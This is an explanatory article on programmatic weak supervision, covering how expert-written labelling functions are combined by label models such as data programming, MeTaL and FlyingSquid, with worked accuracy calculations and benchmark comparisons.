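# Weak supervision: training models from labelling rules that experts write

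## Labels, labelling functions and the training pipeline

Weak supervision is a family of methods for training machine learning models on labels from cheap, error-prone sources. In its best-known form, experts write short rules that label examples automatically, a statistical model combines the rules' outputs, and a second model learns from the result. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) set out the theory behind this form in *Data Programming*. Their group at Stanford University then built Snorkel, a software system for it whose users have included Google, Intel and the Stanford Hospital. The appeal is that an expert states a piece of knowledge once and a computer applies it to thousands of examples. Developers of language models now do something similar when they write principles or grading criteria and have another model apply them. In both settings, it matters how far instructions written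 in advance can replace human judgement of each case.

### Supervised learning and its measures

Supervised learning fits a model to examples whose answers people have already supplied. An example might be an email, an X-ray or a sentence, and its label is the answer, usually one of a short list of classes such as "spam" and "not spam". During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions agree closely with the labels. Developers then test the model on examples that were not used in training. A hand label is a label that a person gives to one example and that everyone treats as correct.

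The simplest measure of success is accuracy, the share of predictions that are right. It misleads badly when one class is rare. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2019) describes a project with the US Food and Drug Administration to find chemical reactions in research abstracts, where only 4.1% of the candidate pairs of substances were real hits. A program that always answered "no" would have been 95.9% accurate but found no reactions.

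For such tasks researchers report precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of the actual positives that the model finds. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It stays close to the lower of the two, so a model with perfect recall but 5% precision scores under 10 out of 100. One task that recurs throughout this literature is finding statements that a chemical causes a disease. On this task, a model that Ratner and colleagues trained on hand labels reached a precision of 39.9 and a recall of 58.1, for an F1 of 47.3. Some papers instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50, and a perfect model scores 100.

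Neural networks have made labels the bottleneck in training. They learn which properties of the input matter, which engineers used to specify by hand, but they often need tens of thousands to millions of labelled examples to perform at their best. For everyday concepts, a project with enough money and time can collect these labels. *A Survey on Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Roh, Heo and Whang, 2018) cites ImageNet, a collection of tens of millions of images that online workers sorted over several years. Online workers needed about ten seconds to judge whether a news sentence described two people as married, a rate of roughly 2,500 labels in a seven-hour day.

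Few people can label a chest X-ray, a contract clause or a pharmacology abstract, and those who can have other work to do. In *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning*, Whang, Roh and colleagues (2021) call domain experts an expensive last resort for labelling. The expense also tends to recur, because projects redefine their classes and the old labels no longer fit. Each label also captures very little of what the expert knows. According to *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (2018), a yes-or-no label provides one bit of information, so when a radiologist labels a scan abnormal, the training set doesn't include the reasons.

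### Forerunners and neighbours

Distant supervision takes its labels from an existing database. Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009), in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, used Freebase, a large public collection of facts. If Freebase listed two people as married, a sentence that named both became a training example for marriage. According to course slides from the University of Washington, the experiment covered 102 relations and 1.8 million instances, far more than annotators could have produced. These labels can be wrong, because a sentence can name a husband and wife without saying that they are married. Distant supervision originally relied on one such source and treated its labels as free of error, as *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) points out.

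Crowdsourcing collects labels from many non-experts, often several per example, and reconciles their answers. In the 1970s, statisticians found how to estimate each person's error rate without knowing the right answers, and researchers later applied the idea to weak supervision. But crowdsourcing uses many workers who each label a small part of the data, whereas a typical weak supervision project has a few dozen rules that each run over all of it.

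In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label next, usually those on which the current model is least certain. Semi-supervised learning extends the labels from a small labelled set to a large unlabelled one, for instance by adding the model's own most confident predictions to its training data. Both methods get more out of a limited number of hand labels. In weak supervision, the expert instead writes general rules that each cover many examples. A project can combine weak supervision with either method.

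The term "weak supervision" has other uses. Whang and colleagues count crowdsourcing and distant supervision as early kinds of it. In computer vision, it often refers to training with labels that are coarser than the task, such as using photographs tagged "dog" to train a model to outline dogs. In *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision*, Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) add "programmatic" for the version with several expert-written rules, though practitioners commonly drop the word.

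### What a labelling function is

A labelling function, often called a rule, is a small program that takes one example and returns either a label or nothing. It "votes" when it returns a label and "abstains" when it returns nothing. Formally, it is a map λ: X → Y ∪ {∅}, where X is the set of possible examples, Y is the set of labels and ∅ means no answer. For tasks with two classes, *Data Programming* (Ratner et al.) uses 1 and −1 for the labels and 0 for no answer.

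The definition allows the program to work in any way. A rule may sometimes be wrong, and it may abstain on nearly every example. Even a hand label fits the definition, as a function that returns one person's answer for one example and abstains on all others. Some later methods broaden the definition. For example, *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) also allows rules that return a probability for each label.

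In the chemical–disease task, for example, each example is a chemical and a disease mentioned in the same sentence, and the label indicates whether the text presents the chemical as a cause of the disease. One rule from the Snorkel paper checks for the word "causes" between the two mentions. If the word is there, the rule votes "true" when the chemical comes first and "false" when the disease comes first. Otherwise it abstains. This rule is a text pattern, the most common kind of rule.

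A second kind of rule looks the example up in a knowledge base. For the same task, the Snorkel team used the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, a catalogue of known links between chemicals and diseases. One rule votes "true" if the pair appears in the catalogue's "Causes" section, and another votes "false" if it appears under "Treats". Distant supervision thus becomes one or two rules among many. Each section has its own rule because one part of a database may be more reliable than another.

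A rule can also use a classifier trained for another purpose. Snorkel's introductory tutorial builds a spam filter for YouTube comments, and one of its rules runs each comment through an off-the-shelf sentiment analyser and votes "not spam" if the text is extremely positive. The rule assumes that such comments are usually sincere, and it votes on only 3.5% of all comments. Rules can also represent people's judgements. In an experiment on the mood of tweets about the weather, the Snorkel team treated each of 102 crowd workers as a labelling function, which voted on the tweets that the worker had graded and abstained on the rest. More recently, developers have also written rules that put a question to a language model.

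### Counting votes

An invented example shows how researchers describe a set of rules. The task is again to decide whether a sentence presents a chemical as the cause of a disease or symptom. Rule A is the "causes" pattern. Rule B looks up the pair in a short imaginary database and votes "yes" if the pair is listed as cause and effect, or "no" if it is listed as drug and treated condition. Rule C votes "no" whenever the sentence contains "no" or "not". A dash marks an abstention.

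| Sentence | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lithium causes tremor in some patients. | yes | yes | – | yes |
| 2. There is no evidence that paracetamol causes tremor. | yes | – | no | no |
| 3. Aspirin relieved the headache within an hour. | – | no | – | no |
| 4. Hearing loss set in after a week of gentamicin. | – | – | – | yes |
| 5. Epilepsy causes many patients to take valproate for life. | no | no | – | no |
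| 6. Ibuprofen did not relieve the migraine. | – | no | no | no |

Coverage is the share of examples with at least one vote. Five of the six sentences have at least one, so coverage is 83%. Overlap is the share with at least two votes. Sentences 1, 2, 5 and 6 have at least two, so overlap is 67%. Conflict is the share on which rules vote for different labels. This happens only in sentence 2, so conflict is 17%. Label density is the average number of votes per example. The rules cast nine votes on six sentences, so label density is 1.5.

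Each rule also has its own coverage: three sixths for A, four sixths for B and two sixths for C. These fractions add up to the density. A team can compute all the figures on unlabelled data, without the last column, so it looks at them first after writing a rule.

The last column, which a real project would lack for most of its data, adds information missing from the counts. Rule A is wrong on sentence 2 because the pattern ignores everything before the chemical's name. Rule C is right on sentence 6 by accident, because the word "not" applies to whether the drug brought relief, not to causation. A simple majority vote would label four sentences correctly, tie on sentence 2 and have no votes for sentence 4.

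Real sets of rules are often sparser than this one. Ratner and colleagues reported these figures in *Data Programming* for four tasks that involve finding facts in text:

| Task | Rules | Coverage | Overlap | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations in news articles | 40 | 29.39% | 1.38% | 0.15% |
| Mutations and their effects | 146 | 53.61% | 26.71% | 2.05% |
| Interactions between genes | 7 | 7.70% | 0.35% | 0.32% |
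| Mentions of diseases | 12 | 53.32% | 31.81% | 0.98% |

A larger set of rules does not reliably cover more examples. The 12 disease rules cover about as many as the 146 mutation rules. In the news task, fewer than one in twenty covered examples have a second vote, so almost every label comes from a single rule and any method of reconciling votes can help with few examples.

A rule can also gain coverage by matching comments it shouldn't. In the Snorkel tutorial, spammers often write "check out my channel", and a rule that looks for the exact words "check out" covers 21.4% of the comments. Searching for "check" alone raises coverage to 25.8%, but some of the added comments are innocent, such as "I'm only checking the views". The tutorial settles on a pattern that matches "check" followed at any distance by "out", which covers 23.4% and also catches "check me out".

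### Features, classifiers and instructions

A labelling function is easy to confuse with a feature because the two can contain exactly the same code. A feature is an input to a model. If the test "the word 'causes' stands between the mentions" is a feature, the training algorithm needs labelled examples to decide how much weight to give it. As a labelling function, the same test produces the labels. Earlier systems translated people's written explanations into logical tests and fed the results to a classifier as features, while *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* used such tests to label a much larger training set. Ratner and colleagues argue in *Data Programming* that labelling functions are also easier to judge than features, because a labelling function can be judged by whether its labels are correct, while a feature's usefulness depends on the training set and the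 rest of the model.

The rules are meant to produce labels for training a classifier, although in principle a team could stop at the rules and let them vote on each new case. In the spam tutorial, a majority vote of ten rules was right on 84.0% of the test comments, and a weighted vote on 86.0%. A plain statistical classifier trained on the weighted votes reached 94.4%. One reason is that the rules can't label a comment that none of them covers, whereas a trained classifier labels every comment. Rules can also use information that won't be available for new cases. In a radiology project, the Snorkel team wrote 18 rules that label cases from doctors' text reports, then used those labels to train a model that takes only the X-ray as input. A new patient's scan has no report yet, so the rules couldn't classify it.

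Written instructions for annotators are a closer comparison, because they too set out in advance what counts as a correct label. But Roh and colleagues observe that guidelines for crowd workers are often incomplete and leave workers unsure what to do in cases that nobody foresaw. The workers then use their own judgement, which may be right or wrong. In Revolt, one system in their survey, workers vote on an example, those who disagree explain their reasons, and others sort the explanations. The project can then decide where the boundary lies after seeing the difficult cases. A program cannot use judgement. It applies the rule literally, as rule C did to the ibuprofen sentence, so any gap in the rule writer's thinking leads to either an abstention or a systematic error.

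### Where rules are hard to write

Some concepts are hard to express as labelling rules. Almost anyone can tell at a glance that a photograph shows someone riding a bicycle, but the computer receives the image as a grid of brightness values, and no short program over those values will identify riding. The usual workaround is to run an existing detector that draws boxes around people and bicycles, then write rules about the boxes. For example, a rule might require the person's box to overlap the bicycle's and extend above it. Such a rule can also match someone standing behind a parked bicycle, which can produce much the same arrangement of boxes.

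The workaround is more effective when the concept is geometric. With software that traced the outline of the aorta in heart scans, a cardiologist could write rules to identify rare malformations of the aortic valve. But Evensen and colleagues (2020), in *Data Programming by Demonstration*, call translating expertise into rules and thresholds "inherently difficult", regardless of the expert's programming skill. Ratner and colleagues concede in the Snorkel paper that the difficulty of writing rules will remain the limiting factor for some tasks.

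A more common problem is that rules are harder to write for the negative class, which in many tasks is everything outside the positive class. Experts can list the ways a text says that a drug caused a rash, but they struggle to list the ways a text fails to say so. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Binary Classification with Positive Labeling Sources*, give the example of detecting automated accounts, which share telltale habits, whereas normal users may behave in any way. They add that some fields never systematically record negative cases, so rule-writers have no negative examples to study.

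The gap affects the finished model. In a workshop where biomedical researchers wrote rules to find married couples in news articles, the participants with the lowest F1 scores tended to be those whose rules cast few negative votes. The best performers wrote one or two broad negative rules and several fairly accurate positive ones. In the experiments of *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* (2023), language models usually refused to propose any negative rule for the chemical–disease task.

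That paper's remedy is a default class, which labels any example that no rule covers as negative. Since only about a quarter of the chemical–disease pairs are true, the default will be right more often than not. But it gives the wrong label to true cases whose wording no rule covers, such as the gentamicin sentence in the table above, which would otherwise have no label.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed WEAPO to work without negative rules, using positive votes alone. It assumes that an example should score at least as high as another if it has all of the other's positive votes and at least one more. It makes no such assumption about two examples whose votes come from different rules, because one reliable rule may be better evidence than two poor ones. Averaged over ten datasets, classifiers trained on WEAPO's labels reached an AUC of 83.2, only slightly above the 82.5 for a majority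 vote and well below the 92.3 for a full set of hand labels.

### From rules to a trained model

A weak supervision project has three stages. First, experts write rules while browsing unlabelled data and, usually, a small hand-labelled development set. A computer then applies every rule to every example to fill a table like the one above, with a row per example and a column per rule. Second, a label model uses the rules' agreements and disagreements to estimate how much to trust each rule, and merges each row into one probabilistic label, such as "80% likely to be spam". (Before data programming, Ratner and colleagues had put the rules in a fixed order and taken the first vote, which could take weeks to tune.) Third, the team trains an ordinary classifier, called the end model, on the probabilistic labels and puts it into use. Training accounts for the uncertainty in the labels by weighting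 the penalty for each prediction. If a comment is 80% likely to be spam, the penalty is 0.8 times the penalty for a comment that is certainly spam, plus 0.2 times the penalty for one that certainly isn't. Some newer methods train the label model and the end model together, but most keep them separate so that a team can replace one without changing the other. People still label some examples by hand to check whether the end model works. In a project on pain reports in the notes of Stanford hospital patients, rules labelled the training set of 225,607 candidate mentions, and people labelled 913 examples for development and 604 for the final test.

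## Estimating how accurate each rule is without correct answers

A label model has to estimate how reliable each rule is, usually without enough correct labels to check against. If a rule votes on 3% of examples, 300 hand labels will test only about nine of its votes. Votes are plentiful, however, and they show how often each pair of rules agrees. Two accurate rules that make their mistakes independently will agree most of the time. If either one is guessing between two classes, they will agree about half the time. Agreement therefore depends on accuracy, and the agreement rates among three rules are enough to calculate how accurate each one is.

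### A model of how rules vote

Dawid and Skene (1979) gave the classic solution, for medical records in which clinicians may enter different answers about the same patient. Their method starts from provisional answers, such as the majority's, and measures each clinician's error rate against them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to clinicians with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise. Crowdsourcing researchers adopted the idea. In *Data Programming*, Ratner and colleagues adapted it to labelling functions, and they note that their model is equivalent to the basic crowdsourcing model when the rules are independent.

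The 2016 model has two equally common classes and gives each rule i two parameters. The propensity βᵢ is the probability that the rule votes on an example at all, and the accuracy αᵢ is the probability that a vote is correct. A rule with β = 0.4 and α = 0.9 votes correctly on 36% of examples, votes wrongly on 4% and abstains on 60%. The model also assumes conditional independence: once the true label is fixed, one rule's mistakes say nothing about another's, so their probabilities multiply. If Y is the true label and Λ is the row of votes from m rules, then

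P(Λ, Y) = ½ × f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

where fᵢ equals βᵢαᵢ if rule i votes for Y, βᵢ(1 − αᵢ) if it votes for the other label, and 1 − βᵢ if it abstains. The ½ is the chance that an example belongs to class Y.

Nobody knows Y, so the model adds up the probabilities for both possible labels, 1 and −1. Maximum likelihood then chooses the parameters under which the observed votes were most probable:

(α̂, β̂) = arg max Σₓ log [P(λ(x), 1) + P(λ(x), −1)]

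Here λ(x) is the row of votes on example x, and the sum runs over all the unlabelled examples. Counting how often each rule votes gives its propensity. To find the accuracies, a computer starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that makes the votes more probable. The original Snorkel code estimated that direction by random sampling. At Google, *Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) calculated it exactly, which roughly doubled the speed and made it easier to spread the work over many machines.

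### Solving for three rules

With three rules, a short calculation can replace the search. Suppose that rules P, Q and R are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and that all three vote on every example. P and Q are both right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of examples and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so they agree on 74% and disagree on 26%. The same arithmetic for the other pairs gives:

| Pair | Both right | Both wrong | Agree | Disagree | Agree minus disagree |
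|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 72% | 2% | 74% | 26% | 0.48 |
| P and R | 63% | 3% | 66% | 34% | 0.32 |
| Q and R | 56% | 6% | 62% | 38% | 0.24 |

A team without correct labels sees only the last three columns, but it can work backwards from them. Define a = 2α − 1 for each rule, so that a is 1 for a perfect rule, 0 for a coin toss and −1 for a rule that is always wrong. For any two rules with accuracies α and α′, agreement minus disagreement is

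αα′ + (1 − α)(1 − α′) − α(1 − α′) − (1 − α)α′ = (2α − 1)(2α′ − 1)

which is the product of their a values. The last column of the table therefore contains three equations in three unknowns. Multiplying the two that involve P and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves a for P squared: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The same steps give 0.6 for Q and 0.4 for R, or 80% and 70%.

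Two rules would not have been enough, because a product of 0.48 fits accuracies of 98% and 75% as well as it fits 90% and 80%. The calculation also assumes that the rules are conditionally independent and that each rule is equally accurate for both classes. Without independence, two rules that copied each other would look accurate merely because they agreed. When rules abstain, only the examples on which both rules in a pair vote are informative. In the news task from *Data Programming*, 1.38% of examples, or about 95,000, received more than one vote. But 40 rules form 780 pairs, so an average pair had only about 120 examples in common.

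### Why the rules must beat chance

0.64 also has a negative square root, −0.8. If P, Q and R were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, every a value would change sign but every product would stay the same, so the rules would agree exactly as often as before. When the classes are equally common, no amount of voting data can distinguish three good rules from three bad ones, because swapping the names of the classes turns one case into the other. Telling them apart requires an extra assumption, usually that the rules are more accurate than chance.

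*Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision* (Ratner, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) shows that if the rules are independent, the sign of one rule's *a* value determines the signs of all the others, so it is enough to assume that the rules are better than chance on average. A single rule that is worse than chance can still be identified because it disagrees with the rest. If some rules depend on each other, the same assumption is usually enough as long as one rule is independent of all the others. If there is no such rule, a team can instead assume that every rule is better than chance.

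Rules close to chance cause a different problem, because small errors in the measured products can then greatly change the estimates. Suppose R were right only 55% of the time, so that its a value was 0.1. Its true products with P and Q would be 0.08 and 0.06, but with 1,000 shared examples a measured product is typically off by about 0.03. If the measured products were 0.11 and 0.03, the formula would put P's accuracy at 116%. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proves an error bound for estimates of this type. The bound has the smallest a value to the fifth power in its denominator, so halving that value makes the bound 32 times larger.

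### From accuracies to a label

Once the label model has estimated the rules' accuracies, it applies Bayes' rule to each row of votes. Suppose P votes "yes" while Q and R vote "no". If the true label is "yes", P is right and the others are wrong, so the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. If the true label is "no", the probability is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. With equally common classes, the chance of "yes" is 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.056), or about 49%, so the two weaker rules narrowly outweigh the most accurate one.

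The calculation amounts to a weighted vote in which each rule's weight is log(α / (1 − α)). P's weight is 2.20, and Q and R have weights of 1.39 and 0.85, for a total of 2.23. If P were right 95% of the time, its weight would be 2.94 and the chance of "yes" would be 67%. The result also depends on the balance of the classes, so a team has to know or estimate it. If only a quarter of examples were positive, as in the chemical–disease task, the chance of "yes" for the same split vote with the original accuracies would be only 24%.

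When all three of these rules vote, the label model always gives the same answer as a majority vote, because any two rules outweigh the third. Both methods are right 90.2% of the time, and the learned weights change only the confidence. In the split vote above, the label model gives "no" a probability of 51%, whereas counting votes would give it two-thirds. At 51%, the label is nearly useless for training the end model. The weights can change the label when a rule abstains. If R abstains and P and Q disagree, a majority vote is tied, but the label model picks P's label with a probability of 69%.

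### The 2016 theorem and its assumptions

Ordinary training needs on the order of 1/ε² hand labels to bring a model within ε of the best achievable loss, the average penalty for its predictions. Halving the gap thus takes about four times as many labels. Ratner and colleagues proved in *Data Programming* that, under certain conditions, a team can get the same rate of improvement from a fixed set of rules by adding unlabelled examples. If the number of examples |S| satisfies

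|S| ≥ (356 / ε²) × log(m / 3ε)

then

E‖α̂ − α\*‖² ≤ mε²  and  E[l(ŵ) − min l(w)] ≤ χ + ε / (27ρ)

The first result means that the squared error of the label model's estimated accuracies α̂, averaged over the m rules, is at most ε². The same bound holds for the propensities. The second result means that the end model's loss l(ŵ) exceeds the lowest possible loss for a model of its kind by at most the amount on the right, where χ is the error left over by the training algorithm and ρ is the strength of a standard penalty that discourages extreme parameters. For 2,000 rules, the condition requires about 313,000 unlabelled examples at ε = 0.1 and about 1.35 million at ε = 0.05.

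The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- Some choice of α and β describes the votes and true labels exactly. This includes conditional independence, equally common classes and a single accuracy for each rule across all its votes.
- Given the votes, an example's other features carry no further information about its label.
- Every rule is between 80% and 90% accurate and votes on between 30% and 50% of examples.
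- There are at least 2,000 rules.
- The algorithm that trains the end model comes within χ of the best result on average.

Ratner and colleagues call the ranges for accuracy and propensity arbitrary but "roughly consistent" with their experience. However, two of their four tasks fall outside these ranges. The news rules and the gene rules each covered less than 30% of examples as a set, so no single rule in either set could have covered 30%.

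The number of rules is a bigger gap, since the theorem assumes 2,000 and the four projects had between 7 and 146. The paper presents 2,000 as a simplification, but the appendix's proof for independent rules requires about 1,900 of them within the stated ranges. A more general version allows any number of rules but requires their votes to leave almost no doubt about the label, which a few dozen sparse rules rarely do. The theorem therefore did not cover the paper's own projects.

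It did predict the direction of later results. In the project on pain reports, the Snorkel team kept the rules fixed and increased the unlabelled data from 100 to 50,000 documents, and the end model's F1 rose by 8.1 points.

### Later estimators

Ratner and colleagues closed part of this gap in 2018 with MeTaL, a method based on matrix completion. The three-rule example shows the principle. Put the products of the a values in a grid and leave the diagonal blank, because comparing a rule with itself reveals nothing:

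| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | ? | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Q | 0.48 | ? | 0.24 |
| R | 0.32 | 0.24 | ? |

If every entry is the product of two a values, each row must be a multiple of the others. This is true only if the diagonal entries are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16, which are the squares of the a values. The votes' covariance matrix records how the votes vary together, and MeTaL solves the same kind of problem on the inverse of that matrix. If two rules don't depend directly on each other, their entry in the inverse is minus the product of two unknowns, one for each rule. MeTaL can recover the rules' accuracies from these unknowns. If a team knows that two rules are linked, it leaves their entry blank too and solves for the rest.

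The method also ran over 100 times faster than the earlier sampling. Its guarantee improves with unlabelled data at the same rate as the earlier one, and holds for small numbers of rules. The method estimates a separate accuracy for each label that a rule can give, which suits the many rules that only ever give one label. These separate estimates added an average of 2.8 points of accuracy on three tasks. The method can also combine rules that work at different levels of detail, such as one that separates people from organisations and another that separates doctors from lawyers.

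Fu and colleagues' triplet method, released as FlyingSquid, uses the three-rule formula directly. Joglekar and colleagues had applied a simpler version to crowd workers in 2013, and Chaganty and Liang used groups of three for a broader class of models in 2014. FlyingSquid adds support for abstentions and for related examples, such as neighbouring frames of a video. It solves many groups of three and takes the mean or median of the answers for each rule. Using randomly chosen groups instead lowered performance by an average of 23.8 points. Because the method requires no search, it fitted the rules for the married-couples task in 0.017 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for data programming. On video tasks it was up to 4,000 times faster than an earlier method designed for sequences, which is fast enough to update the estimates continually as new data arrives.

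Fu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the label model describes the votes and labels exactly. Their bound on the end model's error has two parts that shrink as unlabelled data grows and a third that stays the same. The third part measures how far the label model is from the true distribution of votes and labels.

### Learned weights against a majority vote

Ratner and colleagues report that replacing the Stanford group's earlier first-vote script with the label model raised the end model's F1 by an average of 2.34 points, with gains of 0.5 to 4.9 points on individual tasks. The largest gain was for gene interactions, where only 0.35% of examples had more than one vote, so the label model can hardly have changed many labels. The gain most likely came from marking labels from weaker rules as less certain, so that they counted for less in training.

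A first-vote script is a weak baseline because one poor rule near the top overrides every rule below it. A majority vote avoids this problem and requires no fitting. In the Snorkel paper, Ratner and colleagues found that whether learned weights should beat a majority vote depends on label density.

At low density, few examples receive conflicting votes. If the rules beat chance and vote equally often, even perfect weights improve label accuracy by at most d²ᾱ(1 − ᾱ), where d is the density and ᾱ is the rules' average accuracy. For rules that are 75% accurate and together cast one vote per ten examples, the limit is about 0.2 percentage points.

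At high density, the correct votes outnumber the wrong ones, so weighting adds little. The gain from weighting is at most e^(−2p(ᾱ − ½)²d), where p is the share of examples on which each rule votes. This bound is loose. With 75% accuracy and p = 0.1, it drops below one percentage point only at around 370 votes per example.

Weights should help most in between, where many examples have a few conflicting votes. The Snorkel team's own projects fall at the lower end of that range. The table gives the gain in label accuracy over a majority vote, then the end model's gain over one trained on an unweighted average of the votes. The last column is in F1 points, except for X-rays, which use AUC points.

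| Task | Label density | Gain in label accuracy | Gain in end model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays | 2.3 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 1.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Married couples | 1.4 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Pain reports | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Chemical reactions | 1.2 | 0.1 | 5.5 |

The label gains of 0.1 to 7.0 points somewhat overstate the benefit of learned weights, because the team's formula counts every tied vote as an error for the majority vote, although a coin toss would get half of them right. The chemical-reactions row also shows that label accuracy can be a poor guide to how well the finished classifier performs. True reactions are rare in that task, so a change that hardly affects overall accuracy can greatly change F1. Snorkel includes a procedure that predicts the gain in label accuracy and skips fitting the weights when the predicted gain is small. It recommended a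 majority vote for this task, even though the end model gained more from learned weights here than in any other task.

Bach and colleagues compared learned weights with equal weights on two of Google's content classifiers. In relative terms, learned weights improved F1 by 7.7% for a topic classifier and 1.9% for a product classifier, an average of 4.8%. For the topic classifier, precision nearly doubled while recall fell by about a fifth. In a third project, which had 140 label sources, the engineers also used the estimated accuracies to find previously unnoticed poor sources, then fixed or removed them.

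Fu and colleagues reported the biggest gains when they compared FlyingSquid with a majority vote on seven tasks. With FlyingSquid, the end model's F1 was higher by about 30 points or more on three tasks and by 0.5 to 4.0 points on the other four. In the three tasks with large gains, 3% to 12% of examples were positive, against 32% to 53% in the rest. FlyingSquid takes the class balance as an input, which a plain majority vote ignores, and this may explain much of the difference. Part of the gain also depends on the details of the comparison. Learned weights added 30 points on the married-couples task in this study but only 1.4 in the Snorkel paper, which used a slightly different set of rules and compared against averaged votes.

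Benchmarks that run many methods on the same rules reduce this problem. In *WRENCH*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) tested 83 combinations of label model and end model on 14 classification datasets, and no method was consistently best. FlyingSquid was part of the best combination on four datasets, all with two classes. MeTaL and data programming were each part of the best combination on three, and majority vote on only one. Many of the margins were small. On film reviews, the best combination scored 88.9% and the best with majority vote scored 88.5%. On news topics, the scores were 88.2% and just under 88.2%, but on the married-couples task the gap was ten points. Based on averages across all the datasets, the team recommended MeTaL and majority vote as the label models most worth trying.

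The same team generated artificial rules to find out when the choice of label model matters. The models gave different results when the rules varied widely in accuracy or seldom voted, and their results converged as the rules voted more often. When the rules were uniformly accurate, the models performed about equally well.

WRENCH also includes eight datasets for sequence tagging, in which a model marks the names or terms in a sentence. On these datasets, a majority vote averaged an F1 of 64.4, and FlyingSquid averaged only 38.6. The best method averaged 66.3 and took neighbouring words and the text itself into account.

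In 2025, Zhang, Cai and colleagues, in *Stronger Than You Think*, introduced BoxWRENCH, a benchmark of harder tasks with more carefully written rules. They trained each end model on weak labels and then trained it further on hand labels. With all the available hand labels, the scores out of 100 were as follows, with F1 in the first column and accuracy in the others:

| Source of labels | Unfair contract terms | Chemical–protein relations | Voice-assistant requests |
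|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 58.2 | 82.0 | 89.9 |
| Dawid–Skene | 57.2 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
| Snorkel | 55.7 | 81.4 | 89.9 |
| FlyingSquid | 35.2 | 81.3 | 89.4 |
| Hand labels only | 34.7 | 81.6 | 89.8 |

The right-hand columns are of little use for comparing label models, because with that many hand labels, the hand labels alone do just as well. The comparison is fairer with fewer hand labels. With only 100 for the chemical–protein task, the four label models scored between 60.6 and 62.5, against 50.4 without weak labels. The rules clearly helped, but the method of combining them made little difference. The exception is the contract task, where the 2020 method did far worse than counting votes.

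One reading of this evidence favours learned weights. They take seconds or minutes to fit, indicate how certain each label is, and sometimes improve the classifier more than any single new rule would. On this reading, the benchmarks that show no difference use rules too similar in accuracy for weighting to matter, or enough hand labels to hide the effect.

The other reading is that a majority vote is enough for a well-written set of rules, and that the large gains reflect weak baselines in papers by the methods' inventors. The benchmarks are harder to dismiss over who wrote them, because Alexander Ratner, who led the work on data programming, is an author of WRENCH, and Frederic Sala, who worked on both MeTaL and FlyingSquid, is an author of BoxWRENCH. The benchmark results also contradict the Snorkel paper's claim that modelling accuracies "will not hurt predictive performance", at least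 for FlyingSquid on tasks with many classes.

The second reading is the better starting point for most projects, but learned weights are worth testing when rules differ widely in quality or one class is rare. A few hundred hand labels would be enough to detect a gain as large as the seven points on X-rays, but not a gain of one or two points. Rare classes are harder to test. The chemical-reactions project had 1,292 hand-labelled examples for development, and at a rate of 4.1%, only about 53 would have been true reactions.

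## When rules make the same mistakes

The three-rule equations assume conditional independence, but experts often write rules that go wrong on the same examples. These shared errors then raise the equations' estimates of the rules' accuracy.

### Copies that outvote a better rule

Suppose that rule G is right 90% of the time, rule C is right 70% of the time, and a third rule, C′, always gives the same answer as C. All three rules vote on every example, the two classes are equally common, and G's mistakes are independent of the others'. C and G are both right on 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of examples and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%, so they agree on 66%.

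| Pair | Agree | Disagree | Agree minus disagree | Value if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and C′ | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| C and G | 66% | 34% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| C′ and G | 66% | 34% | 0.32 | 0.32 |

For C, the formula gives a squared *a* value of 1.00 × 0.32 / 0.32 = 1, which corresponds to an accuracy of 100%. For G, it gives 0.32 × 0.32 / 1.00 = 0.1024, so *a* is 0.32 and the estimated accuracy is 66%, which is just the rate at which G agrees with the copies. The label model in effect outputs C's answers with a probability of 100%, although they are right only 70% of the time and G's are right 90% of the time. Adding more unlabelled data only makes the estimates of these misleading agreement rates more precise.

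Ratner and colleagues give a starker example in the Snorkel paper. Five of ten rules are identical and no better than a coin toss, while the other five are independent and 99% accurate. The label model estimates that the identical rules are 100% accurate and the independent rules 50% accurate. Because it assumes that all ten rules are independent given the true label, it can attribute agreement to that label in only one of the two groups. The independent rules all agree on about 95% of examples and the identical rules on every example, so the votes are more probable under the model if the identical rules are right. The resulting labels are correct half the time, whereas a majority vote with ties broken at random would be correct about 74% of the time.

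### Where the overlap comes from

Partial overlap between rules is harder to spot than exact copying. Ratner and colleagues saw Snorkel users write rules that were variations on one text pattern, drew on overlapping knowledge bases, or used two versions of the same text, such as the words of a sentence and their dictionary forms. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) describes a project in which every rule about words was repeated for their dictionary forms. A word and its dictionary form were often identical, and the duplication significantly lowered performance.

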